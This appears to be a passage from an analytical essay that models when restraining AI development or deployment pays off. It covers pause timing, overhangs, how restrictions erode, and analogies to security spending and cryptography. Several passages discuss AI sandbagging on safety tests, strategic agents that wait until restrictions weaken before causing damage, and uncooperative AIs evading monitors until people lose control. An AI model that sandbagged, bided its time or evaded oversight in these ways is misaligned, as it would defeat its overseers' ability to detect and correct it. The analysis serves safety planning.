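Defenders benefited from the months after April 2026 because they used them to repair software, and those flaws stay repaired. Other delays may do less good. If a company keeps a dangerous ability out of reach for a year and nobody uses the year to prepare, the danger is just as great when it arrives. It may even be greater, because the system will have improved in other ways.

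### The case for restraint

Carlsmith argues for restraining AI development because safety research takes time. If a new generation of systems arrives before people have learned enough to keep it under control, they lose control. AIs can do some of this research much faster than people, but they still need time.

How much time is needed depends on the plan for using it. Some writers, including Yudkowsky, want people to stop building advanced AI until biologically enhanced humans can work on the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade. He prefers to have AIs do much of the safety research, and under that plan even a few extra years could matter.

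He also disputes the claim that having rivals makes restraint pointless. Suppose a country puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country is better off racing too. But if the rival is going slowly, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, so the country may prefer to go slowly as well. Each side's choice then depends largely on what it expects the other to do.

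This kind of restraint also erodes. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. If the leader paused, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith therefore doubts that a pause could last for decades. He thinks a pause of a few years is feasible and that those years would be the most valuable for research.

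### When another year is worth waiting for

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The operation may become safer if the patient waits, but the patient may die first.

Let P be the chance that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone, and *m* the yearly risk that people bear while they wait. If a successful launch removes nearly all of that background risk, waiting pays as long as

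yearly fall in P > m × (1 − P)

Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5 per cent, because people alive today have about 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, he assumes, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now and live about 1,400 years. Suppose the launch risk is 20 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. It then falls at first by about 2.1 percentage points a year, barely more than the 2 points needed, and the best wait is only eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for other cases:

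| Yearly cut in the launch risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait before launch makes sense when the risk is high and research lowers it slowly. Very productive research soon makes the risk low enough to launch, and waiting is usually pointless if research achieves almost nothing.

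Carlsmith uses much lower background risks. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75 per cent, die each year. For existential catastrophes from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, he assumes a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent a century. He concludes that even if superintelligence removed both risks, a fall in the AI risk of somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year would justify more delay. He thinks research could easily reduce the risk that quickly for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

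The choice of background risk matters enormously. These are the best waits from Bostrom's formula when the launch risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year:

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom, individual death) | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith, individual death) | 11 years | 6% |
| 0.1% (Carlsmith, other existential catastrophes) | 29 years | 0.9% |

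Carlsmith's death rate is better than Bostrom's for a delay of a few years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 0.78 per cent of the population a year. His 2.5 per cent is an average over the rest of people's lives, including their old age. Over a longer delay, the people alive today would grow older and die at a higher rate, so eleven years is probably somewhat too long.

### Whose interests count

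In his paper, Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. He stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight. They would lose everything if humanity went extinct but very little from a few years' delay, so the 0.1 per cent figure matters more to him than the death rate. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had earlier weighed the same two risks for civilisation as a whole, and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. Concern for future generations therefore doesn't justify waiting until the AI risk is zero. If that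 risk is down to 0.5 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year removes only 0.05 percentage points, less than the background risk adds.

Someone might also care about the future without minding who lives in it. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that if AIs replaced humanity, it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but intelligence from Earth could still spread through the universe. On that view, the loss is much smaller than Carlsmith reckons, and the calculation again mainly concerns people alive today.

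Both models are about delaying superintelligence and the cures it might bring. A narrower restriction can sacrifice much less. If a company keeps its software agent from learning to hack, cancer research goes on as before, so the company should weigh the protection against the software repairs it loses, not against 60 million deaths a year.

### Delay without safety work

In the models so far, safety improves as time passes. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), it depends on how much computing a developer uses for safety research. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a system in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause stops only the second danger. If a system in use has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, another year of use adds a risk of about 11 per cent, unless research lowers the monthly figure.

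In Gan's main scenario, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as a regulator allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving takes about three months with all of the developer's computing power. The research would therefore take at least 17 of the 30 months the regulator allows for development. If it were less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan could meet both the danger limit and the deadline.

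The risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent at the lowest productivity at which Gan's own plan works, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. At that lower productivity, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service. These figures rest on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

### The overhang

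An overhang is capability that builds up behind a restriction and arrives all at once when the restriction ends. Suppose developers freeze the size of their AI systems while the available computing doubles every six months. When they lift the limit after 18 months, they can use

2^(18/6) = 8

times as much computing as before. If a system becomes dangerous at 16 times the original computing, it would have reached that point after 24 months with no freeze. What the freeze buys depends on how developers end it:

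| What developers do | Danger point reached | Time bought | Time spent growing towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never freeze | Month 24 | None | 24 months |
| Freeze, then use all the computing at once | Month 24 | None | 6 months |
| Freeze, then double every three months | Month 30 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Freeze, then double every six months | Month 42 | 18 months | 24 months |

If they use everything at once, the danger arrives no later than it would have anyway, and people have had only six months' experience with systems above the old limit. The row with a doubling every three months matches a commenter's worry on *AI pause will likely backfire* that a temporary slowdown could delay powerful AI but shorten the critical period before it.

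For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases where steady growth paused for an outside reason and then rapidly returned to the old trend. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963 because of the Second World War and its aftermath. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers could put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years. It still did not quite reach the old trend, and progress soon stopped again.

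Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When American scientists ended their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different organisms, strict rules replaced it. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people and reduces demand for the inputs that are supposed to keep improving. He still considers an overhang in AI plausible, but not the most likely result of a pause.

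A commenter on AI Impacts' blog objects that AI may be unusual because its main constraint could be computing power, which will get cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI. But limiting computing power may slow other kinds of progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that researchers need computing power to run experiments that lead to better methods. In that model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AIs can complete. If the rest of AI progress also slowed to one doubling a year during the freeze, the jump after 18 months would be 2.8-fold instead of eightfold. The paper's assumption rules out AIs that rapidly improve their own methods without more computing power, which is the case that worries many people most.

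Heninger's reasons apply to whole industries and are less reassuring about a limit inside one company. If a company bans its software agent from the network for 18 months while upgrading the underlying model, no investors or engineers leave, and somebody can lift the ban in an afternoon. What the agent can do then jumps suddenly. A similar jump happens by accident when a better scaffold brings out abilities a model already had, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

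Gradual erosion makes an overhang smaller, because less capability is left to return all at once when the restriction ends. After 18 months, the agent's security filter holds back only 7.5 of its original 60 percentage points, so removing it then would cause only a small jump. Lifting a network ban that had stayed fully effective could cause a much larger one.

### Lifting a limit in steps

The usual reply to the overhang objection is that developers can lift a limit gradually. Carlsmith wants restraint to continue at each new level of ability, with a way to approve the next step once developers have shown that it is safe. He thinks a single long pause, after which the race resumes unchanged, is the wrong model.

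The extra computing can even help. In Gan's scenario, a developer normally spends half its computing on making systems more capable. Computing quadruples in a year, so a developer who starts a year late can follow the original path with an eighth of its computing and spend much of the rest on safety.

This requires somebody with the authority to control the pace. One company can do it for its own agent, but rivals under an agreement may not trust one another. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After both have kept to the agreement for 24 months, it would need less than six, because computing has kept growing. The longer the two sides cooperate, the less warning the leader has if the follower breaks the agreement.

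### Early time and late time

Bostrom expects extra time to be most valuable just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then examine the real system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, safety work cuts the launch risk by 5 per cent a year before the system exists, and at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months afterwards. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, 3.6 months of work before the system exists would reduce it to 19.7 per cent, while the same amount of work just afterwards would reduce it to 13.9 per cent.

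Bostrom's advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers in this scenario could choose their speed, they would do best to skip five years of early research and then pause for 1.3 years. But in the model, progress at the end is just as rapid however little they did before. Real researchers would probably waste some of those 3.6 months building tools and tests they could have prepared earlier.

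Extra time late in development also brings better evidence about safety. Bostrom models a series of safety tests that riskier systems fail more often. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In another, the wait is two years shorter and the risk slightly higher. A system that deliberately underperformed on the tests would undermine this benefit.

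People give up less when restrictions come early, because the systems are less useful then. Suppose the value of an AI's work doubles every six months. A month of restriction then sacrifices an eighth as much value if developers impose it 18 months earlier. In Bostrom's scenario, late research is about twenty times as productive as early research, so a late restriction would still yield more research for the value given up.

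Developers may not be able to delay at that late stage, however, because the system will be worth a fortune and rivals will be close behind. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead at four to eight months. That would cover the first 3.6 months of late research but not the further year that Bostrom's model recommends. Saving a restriction for the end also does nothing to prevent earlier disasters. Carlsmith adds that if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, the background risk will rise, and waiting at a late stage will become more dangerous.

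Restricting too early also carries a political risk. Bostrom warns that people may decide a premature pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped.

### Learning from the systems themselves

A restriction can also keep people from gaining the experience they need to make a system safe. Researchers who are allowed to study only weak models might develop methods that fail on strong ones. Bostrom adds that during a pause, society has no chance to get used to somewhat stronger systems before much stronger ones arrive.

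This objection is strongest against limits on training, because nobody can study a system that hasn't been built. Limits on access still let the developer examine the system, but people use it less, so rare faults take longer to appear. Suppose the software agent makes a dangerous mistake in one repair out of 10,000. At 60 repairs a day, one company has about a 17 per cent chance of seeing the mistake within a month. If a hundred companies used the agent, at least one would almost certainly see it in that time.

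More use is a good way to learn only if people can survive the mistakes. Engineers can learn from a broken database, but not from a catastrophe that leaves no one able to respond. A developer can therefore often learn more safely by letting many people use a system whose tools limit the damage than by giving a few people a system without limits.

Even a long record of safe use can be misleading if the AI system is a strategic agent. If it behaves well because a restriction makes an attack unlikely to succeed, that record is poor evidence of how it will act once the restriction is gone. Lifting the restriction in small steps helps if the system misbehaves at an early step, when people can still stop it, but a patient system might wait until the last step.

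## At what erosion rates a restriction is worth its cost

A company that restricts its software agent loses some of the agent's work every month, and the protection it gets shrinks as the restriction erodes. A simple model can compare the lost work with the protection, but only as an illustration with invented numbers, because nobody has measured the half-life of a real restriction or reliably estimated the harm it prevents.

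### The break-even point

Suppose a new limit prevents expected harm worth *b* a month and costs *c* a month in lost usefulness. If its effect decays at a constant rate λ, then after *t* months it prevents harm at a monthly rate of

b × e^(−λt)

and its half-life is h = ln 2/λ. The limit pays for itself as long as this rate is above *c*, which is until

t* = (1/λ) × ln(b/c) = h × log₂(b/c)

A company that drops the limit at that moment has gained, in total,

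G = (b − c − c × ln(b/c))/λ

Let *b* be 8 and *c* be 2, both in thousands of dollars a month. The table compares a limit with a six-month half-life to one with a two-month half-life.

| | Six-month half-life | Two-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to drop the limit | 12 months | 4 months |
| Harm prevented by then | 52 | 17 |
| Usefulness lost by then | 24 | 8 |
| Net gain | 28 | 9 |
| Net gain after a set-up cost of 15 | 13 | −6 |

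If a limit has no set-up cost, it is worth imposing whenever *b* is greater than *c*, however fast it erodes. Even a limit with a half-life of one week gains something before it fades. If *b* is less than *c*, the limit is a net loss from the first day, and would be even if it never eroded. How long to keep the limit depends on the erosion rate and, more weakly, on the ratio of *b* to *c*. Doubling that ratio adds only one half-life to the time the limit is worth keeping.

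A limit that fades quickly may not last long enough to recover its set-up cost. Filtering training data and building an isolated machine both have set-up costs. With a set-up cost of 15, the limit needs a half-life of at least 3.2 months to break even.

The company might also be able to renew the limit, for example by filtering the data again for each new model. If each renewal costs 15 and restores the full effect, the company does best to renew the six-month limit about every seven and a half months instead of dropping it at twelve months. It then gains about 1.35 a month for as long as renewal keeps working. No renewal schedule makes the two-month limit worthwhile at that cost.

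### When nobody notices the decay

To drop a limit at the right time, a company has to know how much of the limit's effect is left. Infrequent tests, weak elicitation and sandbagging can all hide the decay. Suppose the company notices nothing and keeps either limit for 24 months, and so loses 48 in usefulness. The six-month limit prevents harm worth 65 in that time, for a net gain of 17, but the two-month limit prevents only 23, for a net loss of 25. (Neither net figure includes a set-up cost.) The total loss of usefulness catches up with the total harm prevented after about 34 months for the six-month limit and 11 for the two-month one.

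A forgotten limit is worse if it also gives the company false confidence. Suppose the unrestricted agent would do expected harm of 10 a month, and the limit stops 80 per cent of it when new. If the company trusts the limit and gives the agent 10 per cent more work, the harm that still gets through rises by 10 per cent. For the six-month limit, this adds about 17.5 of harm over 24 months, which cancels the whole gain. If the company drops the limit after 12 months and returns to its old level of use, the extra harm is only about 7, and a gain of 21 remains. These figures leave out the value of the additional work.

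Measuring the half-life is also valuable. If the company thinks six months and two months are equally likely, it should drop the limit after about seven and a half months, for an average gain of 15.8. If it measured the half-life at the start, it could keep the limit for 12 months in the first case and 4 in the second, and gain 18.6 on average. It should therefore be willing to pay nearly 3 for the test, a tenth of the most it could hope to gain from the limit.

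### Where the model fails

Some limits work fully until somebody finds a trick that defeats them. Suppose a working limit has the same chance of failing each month, and let its half-life be the time by which there is a 50% chance that it has failed. If nobody notices the failure, the expected gains are the same as with smooth decay, because the chance that the limit still works falls along the same curve.

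But if the company learns of the failure at once, it can drop the limit the same day. The expected gain is then (b − c)/λ, or 52 for the six-month limit and 17 for the two-month one. With a set-up cost of 15, the two-month limit gains about 2 instead of losing 6. A detection delay of five weeks would cancel that gain. A short-lived limit can therefore be worth imposing if its failure is obvious, but the company still needs another protection ready for when it fails.

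In the model, harm that doesn't happen this month counts as prevented, but a strategic agent may only have postponed it. Suppose an agent would do 100 units of damage on its first day without a limit, but with the limit would wait a year and then do the same damage. The restriction would sacrifice 24 units of usefulness and prevent no damage. It is worthwhile only if the damage is at least 24 per cent smaller after the wait, which would require other defences to reduce it by about 2.3 per cent a month. As in Bostrom's timing model, the value of the delay depends on how fast safety improves in the meantime.

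**Irreversible harm.** Suppose a limit at first lowers the chance of an irreversible $1 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points a month, which saves $1 million a month on average. If the limit costs $2,000 a month, it is worth its cost for about nine half-lives, by which time it has lost 99.8 per cent of its effect. But the company would be almost unprotected for most of that period, so it may need to stop relying on the limit years before it stops paying for it. Averages are also a poor guide because a company that suffers such a loss may not survive to collect the gains of later months.

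### A comparison with spending on computer security

Economists have a standard model for the related question of how much a firm should spend to protect its information. In it, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, let *L* be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attempts one. The attempt succeeds with probability *v* if the firm does nothing more, and with a lower probability S(z, v) if it spends *z* dollars. The expected net benefit is

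[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. Suppose *L* is $400,000, an attempt is certain to succeed with no spending, and the first $100,000 of spending would halve its chance of success. In one version of the model, the firm should spend $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss with no spending. If an attempt started with only an even chance of success, the firm should spend about $41,000, or about 21 per cent of the expected loss.

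Gordon and Loeb prove that for two broad families of the function S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. They leave open whether this limit holds more generally, but relaxing one of their conditions on S can raise it to 100 per cent.

In one of the two families, protection becomes extremely expensive when the information is very exposed. With the same *L*, the firm should then spend money only if *v* lies between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is already fairly safe, and above it spending reduces the risk too little. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a plan to sell part of a business, which could leak from so many sources that watching employees may not be worth the expense. Training an open-weight model to refuse requests may be a similar case, since anyone can undo it with a little fine-tuning. In both cases, even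 a large danger does not justify spending on protection that barely reduces the expected loss.

A company can't use the 37 per cent ceiling to decide whether a restriction is worth its cost. The ceiling applies only to the best possible spending, so spending below the ceiling can still lose money. The forgotten two-month limit, for example, costs 48 over 24 months, which is 20 per cent of the 240 in harm the unrestricted agent would have done. That is well below the ceiling, but the limit still costs 25 more than the harm it prevents.

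Gordon and Loeb's model also has no erosion, because it covers only a single period. As in the break-even model, a large enough fixed set-up cost rules out any investment. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses, where they consider it unrealistic to assume that a firm cares only about averages. Their results therefore suit a company worried about stolen customer records better than one worried about an AI takeover.

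### When erosion feeds on itself

The break-even model treats the erosion rate as fixed, but in a 2026 model by the research group EleutherAI, protection against misbehaving AIs depends partly on how many such AIs already exist. The EleutherAI model divides the AI work that goes into building the next generation of AIs into cooperative work, which helps people oversee and correct later systems, and uncooperative work, which makes later systems harder to oversee.

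Uncooperative work starts at 5 per cent of the total. It reproduces itself as well as cooperative work does, and about 6 per cent of cooperative work accidentally produces more of it. People and cooperative AIs build monitors and fix the faults they find, while uncooperative AIs develop ways to evade detection. Growth in automation also creates new places for faults to hide, even if no AI is trying to hide them. If *m* stands for the accumulated monitoring and *e* for everything that escapes it, the share of misbehaviour that people can observe is

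O = m/(m + e)

EleutherAI puts this share at about half today. It estimates from the safety reports on five Anthropic models that a known kind of misbehaviour becomes half as common in about four months. A shorter half-life is better here because it means the fault declines faster.

On the central path, the uncooperative share rises to about 25 per cent and stays there. EleutherAI treats anything above 10 per cent as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. Either roughly tripling monitoring or fixing known faults six times as fast would keep the share below 10 per cent. But even extremely fast repair wouldn't bring it below about 8 per cent, because some faults would still be undiscovered.

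Control usually declines gradually. The uncooperative share passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after AIs start contributing as much to AI development as people do. A sudden rise in accidental misbehaviour can make control fail abruptly, but it also tends to cause a temporary increase in the misbehaviour people observe, because new uncooperative AIs need time to work out how to hide. Slow deterioration may leave no such sign. In EleutherAI's simulations, every good path has a bad one that looks almost the same from outside, so a clean record is never proof of safety.

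The uncooperative share stays below 10 per cent in 35 per cent of the simulated futures, but in only 20 per cent when the rates of accidental misbehaviour and self-reproduction vary strongly over time, with occasional extreme swings. Variation reduces safety because a bad spell can lead to a permanent loss of control, while good spells add little safety. A restriction with an acceptable average erosion rate may therefore still not be worthwhile if its effect sometimes drops sharply.

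These percentages are not forecasts, because EleutherAI had no strong reason for some of the model's most important parameter values, such as the assumption that uncooperative AIs are twice as productive at evasion as cooperative ones are at monitoring. The model also counts all of today's misbehaviour as the kind that spreads to later systems, although little of it does so now. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5 per cent. The model also assumes that corrections never hit cooperative work by mistake, which leaves out many of the drawbacks of control, so it can show which efforts keep misbehaviour down but not whether their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

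### Cryptography as a precedent

Cryptographers have long relied on protections they expect to weaken. An encryption key of a given length becomes easier to break every year, because computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2001) used these trends to recommend minimum key lengths for each year.

They started from DES, an American encryption standard introduced in 1977 with a key of 56 bits, and assumed that it was good enough for commercial use until 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The amount of computing that is safely out of an attacker's reach in year *y* is then

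I(y) = I(1982) × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10)

For 2026 this is about 14 billion times the 1982 figure. A cipher like DES, in which sender and receiver share a key, would need a 90-bit key to match the protection DES gave in 1982. For RSA, a widely used system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, Lenstra and Verheul also assumed that attack methods become twice as effective every 18 months, and they arrived at a key of 2,236 bits for 2026.

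Under these assumptions, the safety margin of a shared key halves about every 16 months, and that of an RSA key about every eight. Eight months is not much longer than the half-life of the software agent's filter, yet designers can plan to use RSA for decades because a large margin is easy to add. Each extra bit in a shared key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so one bit adds about 16 months and 16 bits add more than 20 years. Developers of AI restrictions have no comparable way to build in a longer life in advance, or even an agreed unit of strength.

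A schedule for key lengths addresses only the failures caused by short keys. Lenstra and Verheul report that in their experience nearly all failures come from badly designed systems or weak passwords instead. They describe networks that accepted 14-character passwords but encrypted each half separately. An attacker could guess seven characters at a time, so the extra length added almost no security.

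They also left quantum computers out of their schedule, though a large enough one would break RSA whatever the practical length of the key. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, addressed that threat and argued that organisations have to replace their encryption before such a machine exists. The rule that carries Mosca's name is that an organisation has a problem if

X + Y > Z

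where X is how long its information must stay secret, Y is how long it needs to switch to new encryption, and Z is the time until somebody can break the old kind. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, switching takes five, and a capable quantum computer is twelve years away. Records encrypted just before the switch is complete will then be exposed for their last three years, because an attacker can copy them now and decrypt them later.

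Y corresponds to the response time in the rule that protection must outlast detection and response. Mosca adds X, which is how long old copies remain dangerous after the owner has switched. Open-weight models have the same problem. If people keep using a filtered model for three years after its developer releases a safer one, the filter has to last for those years too.

### A forecast that events overtook

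Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make their forecast worthless. In the 1980s, a new kind of attack had suddenly broken a popular family of encryption systems. In 2026, AI systems began to supply such ideas. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Nobody depended on HAWK yet, so no system in production was affected.

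On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies still moved up replacing their own encryption from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the US government's call for everyone to switch as soon as possible.

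In Mosca's terms, Z (the time until the encryption is broken) had suddenly become shorter or at least much less certain, and the companies responded by cutting Y (the time needed to switch). They could do that because a replacement already existed. Suppose an organisation has secrets that must last three years, needs five years to switch, and expects its encryption to hold for ten. It has two years to spare. If a discovery cuts the ten years to four, a five-year switch is too slow, but a six-month switch still works.

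An AI developer's forecast of how long a restriction will last is likely to be less reliable than a cryptographer's forecast, because it rests on far less data, and the developer usually has no tested replacement. These are reasons to keep a wide safety margin and fund work on a replacement, even when the measured half-life seems long enough.

### When a restriction pays

The figures below come from the illustrative model, with *b* = 8 and *c* = 2. They include a set-up cost only where the table shows one.

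| Conditions | Does the restriction pay? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The limit costs more than the harm it prevents when new | No, at any erosion rate | *b* is less than *c* |
| Slow erosion, which the company notices | Yes | Gains 28 in 12 months, or 13 after a set-up cost of 15 |
| Fast erosion, which the company notices, and no set-up cost | Briefly | Gains 9 in four months |
| Fast, smooth erosion and a high set-up cost | No | Loses 6 |
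| Slow erosion that nobody notices | Yes, but less, and only if people don't take extra risks | Gains 17 in 24 months; 10 per cent more use wipes this out |
| Fast erosion that nobody notices | No, if the limit stays in place for long | Loses 25 in 24 months |
| Sudden failure that the company notices at once | Yes, even if the limit is short-lived | Gains 2 with a two-month half-life and a set-up cost of 15 |
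| Slow erosion, with affordable renewal | Yes, as long as renewal restores the effect | Gains 1.35 a month with a six-month half-life and renewals at 15 each |
| An agent that waits for the limit to weaken | Only if other defences improve enough during the delay | They must cut the damage by about 2.3 per cent a month over a year |
| A small chance of enormous, irreversible harm | Usually, but the company needs another safeguard long before the break-even point | Pays for nine half-lives when *b* is 500 times *c* |
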